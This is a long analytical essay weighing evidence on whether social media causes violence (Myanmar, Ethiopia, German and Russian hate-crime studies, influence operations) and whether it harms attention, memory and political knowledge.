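The evidence on the festival is stronger than the evidence on the tweets. Trump may have tweeted about Muslims when they were already in the news. Cable channels also talked about Muslims more after his tweets, so television could have caused some of the later crimes. The festival result could still be skewed by reporting, since Twitter users may be more likely to report hate crimes or draw attention to them. Counties with more users could then record more crimes even if no more took place.

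Bursztyn, Egorov and colleagues (2019) used a similar accident in *Social Media and Xenophobia*, a study of the Russian network VKontakte. The first users were largely fellow students at the founder's university in St Petersburg. Cities that happened to have more students there at the time got the network earlier, and more of their residents ended up using it. Wider use led to more ethnic hate crimes, but only in cities where nationalist feeling had been strong before the network arrived. The effect was larger for crimes with several attackers, which suggests that VKontakte helped people find accomplices.

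If hateful posts add to violence, deleting them should reduce it, most of all where many people were seeing them. A German law passed in June 2017 allows a test of this. Under the law, social media companies face fines of up to 50 million euros if they fail to delete obviously illegal content. In *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate*, Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz (2022) found that the law reduced anti-refugee hate crimes in towns with more far-right Facebook users.

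This evidence is useful because it tests something a government can do. But the refugee crisis was fading by the time the law took effect, so attacks may have fallen fastest in the towns that had seen the most of them, regardless of what Facebook deleted. Two of the three authors also wrote the earlier German and American studies, so much of the evidence for an effect comes from one small group of researchers using related methods.

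### Why the same medium can have different effects

The Russian study found that social media increased hate crimes only where nationalism was already strong, and studies of other media have found similar patterns. Danning describes one showing that Nazi radio propaganda led to more denunciations of Jews in places with a history of antisemitism but backfired in places without one. Another study found that broadband internet increased racial hate crimes in the United States only in areas with more racism. In Rwanda, RTLM had less effect in villages where more people had been to primary school, perhaps because people who could read had other sources of news.

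Some studies find no effect, or an effect in the other direction. Access to West German television made no difference to protests in East Germany. Better mobile phone coverage was associated with more collective violence in Africa but fewer attacks on government and coalition troops in Iraq. Violent films seem to reduce violent crime while they are showing, because people who might otherwise be fighting are at the cinema.

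How much violence a medium causes therefore depends on what people broadcast or post, who receives it and what they already want to do, so it is risky to apply the German figure of one tenth to other countries. No comparable estimate seems to exist for Myanmar or Ethiopia, where the violence linked to Facebook was far deadlier.

### What a share says about danger

People chose to kill, but that doesn't reduce the share of the deaths attributable to Facebook or RTLM. Suppose a presenter reads out an address, and a listener who would never otherwise have found it goes there and kills the person inside. The victim would have lived if either the broadcast or the listener's choice had been absent, so 100% of the death is attributable to each.

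Shares of this kind can add up to more than 100%. RTLM's share in the genocide is 10%, while human decisions have a share of nearly 100% and the government's orders probably have a very large one too. The shares don't divide up the blame, so a man who killed his neighbour after listening to RTLM is as guilty as a killer who never owned a radio.

The harm a medium causes also depends on the total harm, not just the medium's share of it. The estimated shares for RTLM in Rwanda and Facebook in Germany are both about one tenth, but in Rwanda that may mean tens of thousands of deaths, while in Germany it means a few hundred incidents, few if any of them fatal.

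Estimates like these describe what would have happened without a particular medium. They assume that nothing would have replaced it, which may be unrealistic. If RTLM had gone off the air, the government might have put the same messages on Radio Rwanda or relied more on officials going from village to village. Yanagizawa-Drott did not include any such response in his calculation, so his figure may overstate how many lives silencing the station would have saved.

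This question mattered in practice when Roméo Dallaire, who commanded the United Nations peacekeepers in Rwanda, asked other countries to jam RTLM's signal. The American defence department put the cost at about $4 million, and State Department officials decided against it. Opponents argued that jamming would violate Rwanda's sovereignty and the right to free speech. If the station caused 50,000 deaths, and jamming from the first day would have prevented them all, it would have cost about $80 a life. Both assumptions are generous, but even if jamming had prevented only one in a hundred of those deaths, it would still have been cheap, at about $8,000 a life.

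The two cases also differ in intent. RTLM's managers were trying to get people killed, and the international tribunal for Rwanda convicted its founders for their part in the genocide. Facebook was trying to keep Germans using its service, so the German estimate, if it is right, measures violence that the company did not intend. Somebody who used the same service to cause violence deliberately might cause more.

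## How has social media been used to attack people?

Myanmar's military ran a secret network of Facebook pages that spread hatred of the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, while its soldiers killed thousands of them and burned their villages. This shows that people will turn social media into a weapon, but not that posts can themselves kill, because soldiers did the killing with guns, knives and fire. It is much harder to tell how much the posts added to the killing.

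### The military's Facebook network

Millions of people in Myanmar came online within a few years, and for many of them the internet meant Facebook. *The Role of Social Media in Fomenting Violence* (Rio, 2020) reports that a SIM card cost about $200 in early 2014 and about $1.50 after two foreign phone companies entered the market. Smartphones came with Facebook already installed, and shop clerks set up accounts for a small fee. By August 2017 Facebook had about 18 million active users in a country of 53 million.

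Myanmar's military added social media to its information warfare training early on and reportedly set up units to produce posts, monitor critics and harass them. These units had as many as 700 officers by October 2018, according to a New York Times investigation republished by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The officers worked in shifts at bases near the capital. The newspaper relied on five people who asked not to be named.

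The network worked roughly like this:

1. Staff created pages about harmless subjects, such as celebrity gossip and beauty tips, and built up large audiences.
2. They slipped rumours and propaganda in among the gossip.
3. Other pages and fake accounts posted the same material, sometimes within minutes, which made a few hundred people look like a large part of the public.
4. Local groups and paid adverts carried the messages to people in particular places or with particular interests.

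The best evidence of who ran the pages comes from the Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar (IIMM), which the UN Human Rights Council set up to collect evidence of crimes there. Its *Anti-Rohingya Hate Speech on Facebook* (2024) studied 43 pages that Facebook had removed. The pages often shared creators and administrators, and IIMM found that their staff regularly posted from IP addresses (numbers that identify an internet connection) that the military also used. This is stronger evidence than investigators of influence operations usually have.

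The IIMM looked at posts from July to December 2017, which includes the seven weeks before the army's main attack began in late August. It classified more than 10,000 posts as hate speech. Under one of them, readers left more than 200 comments calling for people to shoot or kill the Rohingya, or to remove them from Myanmar for good. Dawn quotes the investigators as saying the campaign continued while Rohingya villages burned.

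The military spread some of its propaganda openly. Its commander, Min Aung Hlaing, had more than 1.3 million followers on his own page, where he wrote on 1 September 2017 that "our country has no Rohingya race". Buddhist nationalists ran a separate campaign. In 2016 a monk's account posted a six-minute video re-enacting the rape and murder of a Buddhist woman, and people watched it more than 120,000 times before Facebook took it down.

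Other messages seem to have been meant to start violence directly. In September 2017, a message on Facebook Messenger warned Buddhists that Muslims were planning a jihad on the 11th. Another warned Muslims that Buddhist nationalists would move against them the same day. Rio reports that civil society groups in Myanmar think the military was responsible, but the evidence is weaker than the IIMM's evidence about the pages.

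### What Facebook knew and did

Amnesty International's *The Social Atrocity* (2022) documents warnings that activists gave Facebook, the company now called Meta, from 2012 to 2017. Activists visited its California headquarters several times in that period and said the company risked contributing to a genocide.

Facebook had also had a warning in July 2014, when a post on the site falsely blamed two Muslim men for the rape of a Buddhist girl in Mandalay. Riots broke out within days, and two people died. Calm returned after the authorities temporarily blocked Facebook and imposed a curfew, but we can't tell which of the two worked. These riots are better evidence than the 2017 attacks that social media can lead to deaths quickly, although the rumour might have caused a riot by word of mouth anyway.

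In mid-2014 Facebook had one Burmese-speaking moderator for Myanmar, who worked in Dublin. One of the company's few other responses was to release a set of stickers with peaceful messages, which users could add to hateful posts. The stickers may have spread those posts to more people, because, according to an activist who had promoted them, the ranking software counted each sticker as a sign that people were enjoying the post.

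In April 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, said in an interview that the company's systems had detected the September warnings on Messenger and stopped them. Groups in Myanmar replied in an open letter that they had reported the messages to Facebook themselves, after people had forwarded them for days.

Facebook removed the 43 pages in August 2018, a year after the main attack began, and banned Min Aung Hlaing. In four rounds during 2018 and 2019, it took down 593 pages, 32 groups and 226 accounts for hiding who was behind them. It admitted in 2018 that "we weren't doing enough" to stop people using the service to incite violence, and said it had hired dozens more Burmese-speaking moderators.

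Facebook was careless, despite clear warnings, about somebody else using its platform as a weapon. But the company's own conduct wasn't weaponisation, because it wasn't trying to hurt the Rohingya.

Moderation in Myanmar is still patchy. Human Rights Myanmar recently tracked more than 600 hateful posts on Facebook, Telegram and TikTok. Facebook deleted half of those on its service during that time, but most of the rest stayed up even after the group reported them and appealed. Similar hatred is now spreading in the Southeast Asian countries where many Rohingya refugees live, according to New Mandala's *Online hate endangers the Rohingya as ICJ rules* (2026).

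### The genocide judgment

In 2019, The Gambia, a mostly Muslim country in West Africa, brought a case against Myanmar at the International Court of Justice, the UN's highest court. On 19 November 2026 the court ruled by nine votes to six that Myanmar had committed genocide against the Rohingya during military operations in 2016 and 2017. The court had never before found a state responsible for genocide.

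*The Court Finally Said the Word* (Amos, 2026) reports that, according to the court, Myanmar's security forces killed about 10,000 Rohingya. The court ordered Myanmar to let refugees return safely, to find and punish the people behind the crimes, and to pay the victims compensation, the amount of which is still to be decided.

Genocide requires an intent to destroy a group, in whole or in part. Governments rarely announce this intent, so the International Court of Justice had to infer it. *International Court of Justice's judgment on Myanmar's genocide of Rohingya people* (deHahn, 2026) summarises the court's reasons. Soldiers destroyed Rohingya villages but left other communities in the same places alone. They also attacked children and committed extreme sexual violence, and they did all this systematically and on a large scale.

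The court also relied on Myanmar's long record of discrimination, including hate speech. It found that the state had portrayed the Rohingya "both as subhuman and as a violent threat", and that this had contributed to a climate in which the group could become a target for destruction.

Facebook is a small part of the International Court of Justice's judgment, *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026). Eight of the 646 paragraphs cover a "Facebook military network", and three more deal with hate speech as evidence of intent. The Gambia had used the IIMM's analysis to argue that the military deliberately produced and spread the posts. At a hearing in January 2026, its lawyers also cited a video posted on Facebook in August 2017 in which a soldier encouraged genocidal violence, according to UN News' *Myanmar's Rohingya people called 'Muslim dogs' before attacks, ICJ hears* (2026).

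Hateful posts can show what an army intends even if they persuade nobody, so the judgment is much better evidence that Myanmar's military used Facebook as a weapon than that the weapon worked. Saying that something contributed to a climate is a loose claim about causes, and in this case the claim covers decades of laws and speeches as well as Facebook posts.

Only states can be parties to cases at the International Court of Justice (ICJ), so the judgment binds Myanmar but not Meta, and the court couldn't have ordered Meta to pay anything. IIMM's *The Gambia v. Myanmar Case at the ICJ* (2026) points out that the case also didn't decide whether any individual was guilty of a crime.

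Myanmar's presidential spokeswoman called the ruling unfair, according to AFP's *Myanmar says international court's genocide ruling 'not fair'* (2026), but Myanmar cannot appeal. Some legal scholars also doubt the court's reasoning. Cohen and Shany (2026), in *Gambia v. Myanmar*, argue that it makes genocide hard to tell apart from ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity. The distinction matters in this case because the army killed 1.2% of the Rohingya, by the court's figures, but drove out most of those in northern Rakhine State. It matters much less to the argument about social media, since the posts and the killing happened whether or not the killing was legally genocide.

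### Did the posts add to the killing?

Amnesty makes a stronger claim about Facebook than the court did. It says the company "substantially contributed" to the atrocities because its ranking software promoted posts that incited violence. Amnesty argues that Facebook earns more from advertising when people spend more time on the service, so the software favours posts that get a reaction. Hateful posts get a lot of reactions, so more people see them, including those most likely to act on them.

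The evidence for most of these steps is quite good, because some of it comes from Facebook itself. The company's internal research from 2016 found that its recommendation systems "grow the problem" of extremism. An internal document from August 2019 described virality, recommendations and the pursuit of engagement as a significant part of why hate speech flourished on Facebook. Another, from July 2019, estimated that the company acted against only about 2% of that hate speech.

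But these documents are about Facebook in general, and they don't show how many more people in Myanmar saw a given post because of the software, or what those people then did. UN investigators accused Facebook of playing a "determining role" in the violence, but TIME reported in 2018 that it was impossible to quantify the company's effect because the data weren't available. Rio also says it is hard to connect what happened in Rakhine to individual posts, though she thinks years of propaganda clearly helped, since most of the public supported the army's use of force.

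Facebook may have caused only a modest share of the deaths. The army had driven out about 200,000 Rohingya in 1978 and about 250,000 in 1991 and 1992, long before Facebook existed. Soldiers also act on orders, so commanders may not need to persuade them with posts. Political scientists Oren Samet, Leonardo Arriola and Aila Matanock argued in 2024 that people in Myanmar were highly intolerant of the Rohingya independently of Facebook, which makes it less likely that Facebook turned them against the group.

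Schissler (2024), in *Beyond Hate Speech and Misinformation*, argues that organising a genocide takes more than hatred of the victims. The organisers also have to control their own side by punishing anyone who might help the victims or object, which scholars call in-group policing. From about 2012, Facebook users shared pictures of people being publicly humiliated as "traitors", and in 2014 there was a campaign against peace activists.

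Suppose a Buddhist shopkeeper who is willing to sell rice to Rohingya neighbours sees a photograph of someone being paraded through the streets for doing so. The shopkeeper may stop selling to them without hating them any more than before, so a survey of attitudes would not show the effect. If people across a region reacted the same way, the Rohingya could be left without help from anyone.

Schissler thinks that Facebook changed in-group policing by turning threats into public displays that people across the country could see. This is plausible and fits the studies that found media can add to violence without changing many minds. But it rests on an interpretation of posts and on Schissler's observations from working in Myanmar rather than on a measurement. Schissler asks how many people saw these images and why the software promoted them. Meta could probably answer those questions better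 than anybody else.

A defender of the original argument could therefore accept that Myanmar's military turned Facebook into a weapon but still say it didn't matter much as a weapon. The evidence doesn't settle this. However, about 10,000 people died, so even a small share of deaths caused by posts would matter. If the share were 1%, to take a hypothetical figure, that would be about 100 people.

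### A professor in Ethiopia

Social media posts are more specifically connected to the death of Meareg Amare, a chemistry professor at Bahir Dar University in Ethiopia. He was Tigrayan, and in 2021 the government was at war with the Tigray People's Liberation Front (TPLF). A viral Facebook post identified him as Tigrayan and accused him of links to the TPLF.

*Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* (Gathimba, 2026) reports that users responded to the posts by calling Meareg a "snake" and a threat to the Amhara, the largest ethnic group in the area. Some complained that the posts would only warn him, and urged people to act quickly. On 3 November 2021, three weeks after the first post, a group of men followed him home from the university and shot him dead.

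His son, Abrham Meareg, says that he reported the posts to Facebook before the killing, and that the company didn't tell him it had removed one of them until eight days afterward.

If the users who urged others to act meant what they wrote, they were using Facebook as a weapon, without needing an army or a fake account. RTLM's presenters had done much the same by reading out where Tutsi were hiding. Gunmen killed Meareg, so his death doesn't contradict the claim that posts cannot themselves kill. It is also weak evidence against the claim that social media cannot kill quickly, because three weeks passed between the posts and the killing. That is much longer than a bomb takes, and it gave Facebook plenty of time to delete the posts.

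It is uncertain whether Meareg would have lived without the posts. His colleagues and neighbours presumably knew that he was Tigrayan, and people were killing Tigrayans in several parts of the country. But the posts identified him to strangers and accused him of something that could get a man killed in wartime. A single death has no comparison group, so a court would have to rely on evidence about the killers, such as what they had read and when they decided to act.

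In December 2022 Abrham Meareg sued Meta in Kenya with Fisseha Tekle, an Ethiopian legal adviser at Amnesty who had also been falsely accused on Facebook, and the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan legal group. They allege that Facebook's software amplified hateful posts during the war.

Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no power over it because it isn't registered in the country, and that Facebook's terms of service send disputes to American courts. The High Court disagreed, because moderators working for Facebook were reviewing posts in Nairobi when the case began. It also decided that the questions in the case were important enough for a panel of several judges to hear.

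At the next hearing, on 12 November 2026, Meta was to argue against adding new evidence. Nearly four years after the lawsuit began, the court has not ruled on whether Facebook contributed to Meareg's death.

### The American lawsuit over Myanmar

Rohingya refugees have had less success in the United States, where they sued Facebook in December 2021. The refugees sought about $150 billion in all, according to The Jakarta Post (2024). Two Rohingya women argued that Facebook's algorithms had contributed to the destruction of their villages.

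In 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for Meta under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act. This 1996 law generally prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what its users post. The women had tried to get around it by suing over Meta's own algorithms. They have since asked the full court to rehear the case, and Meta has opposed the request, as Law360's *Meta Says 9th Circ. Needn't Revisit Facebook Genocide Ruling* reports.

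The ruling is not much of a guide to how dangerous social media is. Congress wrote Section 230 to settle who is liable for harm, and it can protect a company even when its service contributed to that harm. Meta has used the same law as a defence in lawsuits over harm to young users. Kenya has no equivalent law, which is one reason the case there matters to both sides.

### Targeting and recruitment in war

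Militaries also use social media to find people to kill. In June 2015 General Hawk Carlisle, then head of the US Air Force's Air Combat Command, said that airmen in Florida had been looking through social media when they found a picture an Islamic State fighter had posted of himself at one of the group's command buildings. The airmen worked out where the building was, and 22 hours later American aircraft destroyed it with three guided bombs.

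Carlisle did not say how many people were inside, and he had an obvious interest in telling a good story. But if the bombs killed anybody, a post led to deaths within a day. Aircraft, another civilian invention, became weapons in the same way in the First World War, when their crews told gunners where the gunners' shells were landing. The case does not refute the claim that posts cannot themselves kill, because the picture hurt nobody until other people decided to drop the bombs.

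This case also differs from Myanmar in who used the service as a weapon. The fighter was only showing off, and it was the Americans who used the service as a weapon. They only had to read, so they didn't need followers, fake pages or help from the ranking software. Deleting every hateful post would not prevent this.

Messaging apps also let a government recruit attackers abroad without sending anybody to meet them. On 20 March 2024 a fire damaged a warehouse in east London that held supplies for Ukraine, including satellite internet equipment. Dylan Earl, a young British man, had organised the attack after contacting the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation, on Telegram. He found another man online, who found others to set the fire. Earl was not there himself. In October 2025 a judge sentenced him to 17 years in prison.

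A foreign organisation deliberately used an online service to arrange the attack. Nobody died, so the fire does not show whether social media can kill, quickly or slowly, but a fire in a city could easily have killed somebody. Telegram is only partly social media. It has public channels with large audiences, but people who plan an arson do it in private chats, where no software ranks the messages, so for the planning Telegram was closer to a telephone.

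### Influence operations

Influence operations seldom aim to kill anyone. The best-known is Russia's campaign before the 2016 American presidential election. Staff at the Internet Research Agency, a company in St Petersburg, posed on social media as Americans of various political views. Facebook later estimated that up to 126 million people might have seen the agency's posts on its service.

The agency sometimes got people onto the streets. In May 2016 two of its Facebook pages, one for Texan nationalists and one for Muslims, advertised opposing rallies for the same time outside an Islamic centre in Houston. Texans turned up on both sides. Advertising the rallies cost about $200, according to Richard Burr, the senator who led the Senate's investigation. The police kept the two groups apart and nobody was hurt.

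Gregory Eady and colleagues tested whether Russian posts that reached American voters on Twitter also persuaded them, in a 2023 study in Nature Communications. They surveyed about 1,500 American Twitter users several times during 2016 and used the accounts these people followed to work out which Russian posts they could have seen. Then they checked whether people with more exposure had changed their opinions or their vote more than people with less.

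Researchers who studied exposure to Russian social media accounts during the 2016 US election found no measurable effect on attitudes, polarisation or voting. Their other results help explain this. One per cent of users accounted for 70% of the exposure. It was concentrated among strong Republicans, most of whom were going to vote for Donald Trump anyway. In the last month of the campaign, people could see about four posts a day from the Russian accounts, compared with 106 from national news organisations and 35 from American politicians.

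This is good evidence that the Russian accounts didn't change large numbers of votes. It can't rule out a small effect, which could have mattered because fewer than 80,000 votes in three states decided the election. The study also covers only Twitter, not Facebook and Instagram, where the agency was very active, or the emails that Russian military intelligence stole from Democrats and leaked, which newspapers reported on for weeks.

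Nobody died in the 2016 campaign, but the agency was trying to damage people's ability to make decisions together, which is part of human capability. If such an attempt counts as harm, the campaign refutes the claim that nobody will turn social media into a weapon. Given Eady's study, the weaker claim that nobody will turn it into a weapon that matters much looks fairly strong, at least for this kind of attack.

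More recent operators have used AI to write their material. In October 2026 OpenAI banned accounts behind one Russian campaign and one Iranian campaign, according to The Record's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026). The Russian operators used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents. They also ran a research centre in Latin America as a front, and its local staff apparently didn't know whom they were working for. Some of the operators' claims spread far enough that officials denied them. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and placed or republished nearly 100 articles under their names in about a dozen outlets.

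OpenAI can see what the operators asked ChatGPT to write, so its account of their methods is probably reliable, but it knows much less about the readers. An official denial shows that a false story got attention, but not that many people believed it. A denial can spread the story further. The Iranian operators' AI-written comments on social media appear to have drawn little attention. The operators seem to have done better by getting articles into outlets that already had readers.

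## What does social media do to people's abilities?

Ordinary use of social media might weaken people's abilities even when nobody is running an influence operation. Some evidence suggests that it does, but most of the effects researchers have found are small, and many studies can't separate the effects of social media from those of other phone use. Social media has also improved some abilities, especially the ability to organise.

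### How ordinary use could weaken attention and memory

One possible cause is interruption. When a notification arrives, people look at it and then need time to get back to what they were doing. Ignoring it may also take effort. *Blocking mobile internet on smartphones improves sustained attention, mental health* (Castelo, Kushlev and colleagues, 2025) cites laboratory experiments in which people did worse at demanding tasks when they heard notifications. In some experiments, just having a phone in view impaired people's memory. That result doesn't always replicate, but analyses that pool many experiments find a small effect.

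Social media may also take time away from sleep and reading. How much this affects people's abilities depends on what they would otherwise be doing. A teenager who scrolls until two in the morning will probably learn less at school the next day, but scrolling instead of watching television may do no harm.

Ranking software fills each person's feed with more of what has kept them watching. People also tend to keep checking when they can't predict which post will be a good one. In 2020 Andrew Guess and colleagues, working with Meta, gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed instead of the ranked one for three months. Those users spent much less time on the services, so the ranking does hold people's attention. The experiment did not test whether it also makes them worse at concentrating on a textbook.

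None of these mechanisms has to cause a lasting loss. Somebody who can't concentrate next to a buzzing phone may concentrate well with the phone in another room. The loss still matters if the phone is always there, but it would be much easier to reverse.

### Two weeks without mobile internet

Castelo and colleagues recruited 467 adults in the United States and Canada who agreed to install an app that blocked the internet on their iPhones for two weeks. Calls and texts still worked, and people could go online on a computer. About half, chosen at random, started straight away, and the rest started two weeks later.

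Participants took a five-minute attention test at the start, after two weeks and after four. They saw a series of pictures and had to press a key for each city but do nothing for a mountain. Only one picture in ten was a mountain, so people whose minds wandered tended to press the key for mountains too.

In the group that started straight away, the average accuracy score rose from 2.75 to 2.91 over the first two weeks, while in the waiting group it fell from 2.85 to 2.81. The waiting group then improved to 3.00 when its turn came. Practice probably doesn't explain this, because the waiting group had already taken the test twice without improving. Across both groups the gain was 0.23 standard deviations, which the researchers compare to ten years of age-related decline, or a quarter of the gap between healthy adults and adults with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD).

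Only 119 of the 467 participants (25.5%) followed the rules by keeping the block on for at least ten of the fourteen days. Attention improved only slightly more among these people (0.26) than among everyone who completed the tests. A partial block may help nearly as much as a full one, but most participants already wanted to use their phones less, and some may have tried harder on the later tests because they expected to do better.

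The finding that 91% of participants improved in at least one of attention, mental health or well-being is less impressive than it sounds. Among people who were still waiting, 46% improved in attention, 52% in mental health and 47% in well-being, presumably mostly by chance. If those three results were independent, about 86% of people who had changed nothing would have improved on at least one. The results are probably related, which would make the figure lower but still high.

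The trial's biggest limitation is that the app blocked far more than social media. Participants also lost email, maps, news, games and shopping on their phones, but could still use social media on a laptop. Their phone use fell by about half, but nobody knows how much of the improvement came from seeing less social media. Sleep and time offline helped explain the gains in well-being, but not the gain in attention. That counts somewhat against displacement as the cause and fits interruption better, though the trial did not test interruption directly.

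### Memory in children who use more social media

The evidence on children is more specific to social media, but it doesn't come from an experiment. *Associations of adolescent social media use trajectories with spatial and verbal memory* (Nagata, Wong and colleagues, 2026) followed 7,528 American children for two years from about age 10 and sorted them into three groups by how their use changed. By age 13, average use was about 0.1 hours a day in the lowest group, 0.8 in the middle and 3.1 in the highest.

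In the memory test, children heard a list of 15 words five times and recalled as many as they could each time. They recalled the list again after hearing a different one, and once more after half an hour. In another test, they had to identify which hand a rotated figure was holding a briefcase in. The table compares the other two groups with the lowest group, adjusted for each child's earlier score and other differences.

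| Test at the two-year follow-up | Average score | Use rising to 0.8 hours a day | Use rising to 3.1 hours a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words over five attempts, out of 75 | 44.2 | 1.38 fewer | 1.90 fewer |
| Words after a second list, out of 15 | 9.7 | 0.38 fewer | 0.61 fewer |
| Words after half an hour, out of 15 | 9.1 | 0.41 fewer | 0.55 fewer |
| Rotated figures, share correct | 0.7 | No clear difference | 0.03 lower |

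The gaps in word memory are about 0.15 standard deviations for the middle group and 0.2 for the highest. These are differences between groups, so they don't show that any child's memory got worse.

Nagata and colleagues adjusted for family income, parents' education, symptoms of depression and ADHD, and time on other screens. But they had no measure of sleep quality, exercise or diet, and they relied on children's own reports of their time on social media. Some of the use they measured took place around the time of the final tests, which makes it harder to tell whether the use came before any difference in ability.

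The table gives another reason for caution. An increase from almost no use to 0.8 hours a day is associated with 1.38 fewer words, while another 2.3 hours a day is associated with only 0.52 fewer. If each hour on social media did the same damage to memory, the second gap should be much larger than the first. Most of the harm might come from the first hour, but it seems at least as likely that families who let a ten-year-old start using social media differ from other families in ways the researchers didn't measure.

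Much of the other research is weaker. *Impact of social media on cognitive development of children and young adults* (Naik, Mathias and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 23 studies, of which 18 measured people at only one point in time and only two were randomised trials. Heavy users tended to have worse attention and working memory, especially those who seemed addicted. Some educational uses of Facebook and YouTube were associated with better language skills.

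### Phones in schools

Telzer and Burnell (2026), in *Smartphone Use During School Hours and Association With Cognitive Control in Youths*, collected hourly records from the phones of 79 pupils aged 11 to 18 in one American school district. The pupils spent an average of 2.22 hours of the seven-hour school day on their phones. The younger pupils spent about 40 minutes of school time on social media. The older pupils checked their phones 64 times.

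Older pupils who checked their phones more often did worse on a test of holding back a response, but total time on the phone made no difference. This fits the idea that interruptions matter more than hours. But only about 30 pupils seem to have been in this part of the analysis, and the result was barely statistically significant. Telzer and Burnell acknowledge that pupils who already struggle to control their attention may check their phones more. Both disclose that they have done paid or expert work for lawsuits over social media.

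School phone bans provide a better test of cause and effect, although they too restrict more than social media. Alp Sungu and colleagues ran a randomised trial with almost 17,000 college students in India, some of whom had to hand in their phones before class. Those students' grades rose by an average of 0.086 standard deviations, and weaker students gained more. Their well-being didn't measurably change.

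Studies of school phone bans without random assignment have had mixed results. Louis-Philippe Beland and Richard Murphy found that test scores at English schools rose by about 0.06 standard deviations after the schools banned phones, and by more than twice that among the lowest achievers. Researchers who repeated the study in Sweden found no effect. Victoria Goodyear and colleagues compared 20 English schools that restricted phones with 10 that allowed them. Pupils at the restrictive schools used their phones about 40 minutes less during school but not less overall, and the researchers found no difference in well-being, sleep or attainment.

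Removing phones from classrooms therefore probably helps some students learn a little more. There is much less reason to think it improves their lives outside the classroom.

### Organising a protest

Social media can also help people do more together. In December 2011, Russians protested in many cities against fraud in that month's parliamentary election. Ruben Enikolopov, Alexey Makarin and Maria Petrova tested whether the social network VKontakte (VK) had helped them protest. As in the study of VK and hate crimes, they relied on how many students each city happened to have at the founder's university.

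A 10% increase in the share of a city's residents using VK raised the probability of a protest by 4.6% and the number of protesters by 19%. Support for the government was, if anything, higher where more people used VK, so the network doesn't seem to have increased protests by turning people against the government. Protests were smaller or rarer in cities whose users were split between VK and Facebook, as one would expect if people used the network to find out where to meet and who else was going.

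This is a real gain in people's abilities, but how they use it depends on what they want. The same network helped people find accomplices for ethnic hate crimes. The protesters failed to overturn the election, and Vladimir Putin won the presidency again three months later. Gathering a crowd is useful, but it is only one part of getting a government to change.

### Paying people to leave Facebook

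The best evidence on political knowledge and polarisation comes from experiments that paid people to stop using Facebook. Hunt Allcott and colleagues ran the best-known one before the American midterm elections of 2018. They paid some users about $100 to deactivate their accounts for four weeks, and compared them with similar users who were willing to accept the same offer but didn't get it.

People who left Facebook gained about an hour a day and spent some of it watching television and seeing friends and family. Their knowledge of the news was 0.19 standard deviations lower. Their views on political issues were 0.16 standard deviations less polarised, although their dislike of the other party was not measurably lower. Their well-being improved by 0.09 standard deviations.

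It is hard to say whether these people became better or worse at making political decisions, because they were less polarised but also knew less. They may have been less polarised partly because they had read less about politics.

Castelo and colleagues say that blocking Facebook improves well-being only 20% as much as blocking mobile internet did in their trial. That comparison probably mixes two scales. They measured their effect against how much people's changes in well-being varied, while Allcott and colleagues measured the Facebook effect against how much people differed from one another. On the second scale, blocking mobile internet improved well-being by roughly a quarter to a third of a standard deviation, so leaving Facebook would still have only about 30% of the effect.

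Results were different in Bosnia and Herzegovina, where Nejla Asimovic and colleagues paid people to leave Facebook for a week in July 2019, during commemorations of the Srebrenica genocide. People who left knew less about current events, as in the United States, but they thought worse of other ethnic groups than people who stayed. Those in towns with little ethnic mixing seem to have been the most affected, perhaps because Facebook was one of the few places where they met anyone from another group.

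Allcott and a larger team repeated the American experiment before the 2020 presidential election, with about 20,000 Facebook users and 15,000 Instagram users. Leaving either platform for six weeks had no significant effect on polarisation or turnout, though it reduced political participation, mainly online. Well-being rose by 0.06 standard deviations among people who left Facebook and by 0.04 among those who left Instagram. Meta helped run the experiment, but the academics had the final say over what they published.

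The 2020 experiment was much larger, so the effect on polarisation in 2018 may have been specific to that year or due to chance. The small gain in well-being is more consistent.

None of these experiments can measure what would happen to politics if everybody left Facebook. They can measure what Facebook does to one user, but a person who leaves still lives among people who use it and hears about whatever they are angry about.

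### Adding up small effects

An effect of 0.1 standard deviations is too small for most parents or teachers to notice in one child, but it could still matter across a country. *Early days, early insights* (2026), an evaluation by Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, makes this argument about small changes after the country introduced an age limit for social media.

Suppose that ten million teenagers take an attention test, that their scores follow a bell curve, and that the lowest 5% find it very hard to cope at school. These figures are invented, but the arithmetic is general:

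1. The lowest 5% are the 500,000 teenagers who score more than 1.645 standard deviations below average.
2. Social media then lowers everyone's score by 0.1 standard deviations. Anyone who would have scored more than 1.545 below average now falls under the same line.
3. That is 6.1% of teenagers, or about 612,000.
4. Social media has therefore put 112,000 more teenagers below the line, and its attributable share is 112,000 out of 612,000, or about 18%.

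An effect that is barely visible in any one teenager could account for nearly a fifth of teenagers in serious difficulty, though this estimate depends heavily on the assumptions.

| Assumed effect of social media | Teenagers below the line | Extra teenagers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 500,000 | 0 |
| Everyone loses 0.02 standard deviations | 521,000 | 21,000 |
| Everyone loses 0.1 standard deviations | 612,000 | 112,000 |
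| One in 20 loses 2 standard deviations, and nobody else loses anything | 794,000 | 294,000 |

The last two rows have the same average effect, but the last one has more than twice as many extra teenagers below the line. A study that reports only the average could therefore miss most of the harm. Averages can also hide people who benefit.

These sums mislead most when the original effect isn't causal. If the memory gap between children with high and low use comes from differences between their families, the right number of extra children affected is zero, and multiplying by ten million makes an error look like a large harm. It is also risky to assume that an effect from a trial of two or four weeks stays the same for years, since people may adapt or the harm may build up.

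The total of 112,000 extra teenagers can also mislead, because most of them were already close to the line and lost only a tenth of a standard deviation each. That is a real loss, but a smaller one than if 112,000 healthy teenagers had suddenly become unable to cope.

### Haidt and his critics

The best-known dispute about social media and young people is mostly about mental health, but also about abilities. In *The Anxious Generation* (2024), the social psychologist Jonathan Haidt argues that phones replaced play as the basis of childhood between about 2010 and 2015. He thinks this harmed children by depriving them of sleep and time with friends, fragmenting their attention and getting them addicted. Rates of anxiety and depression among teenagers, especially girls, rose in several countries at about the same time, and Haidt thinks no other explanation fits the timing and the geography so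 well.

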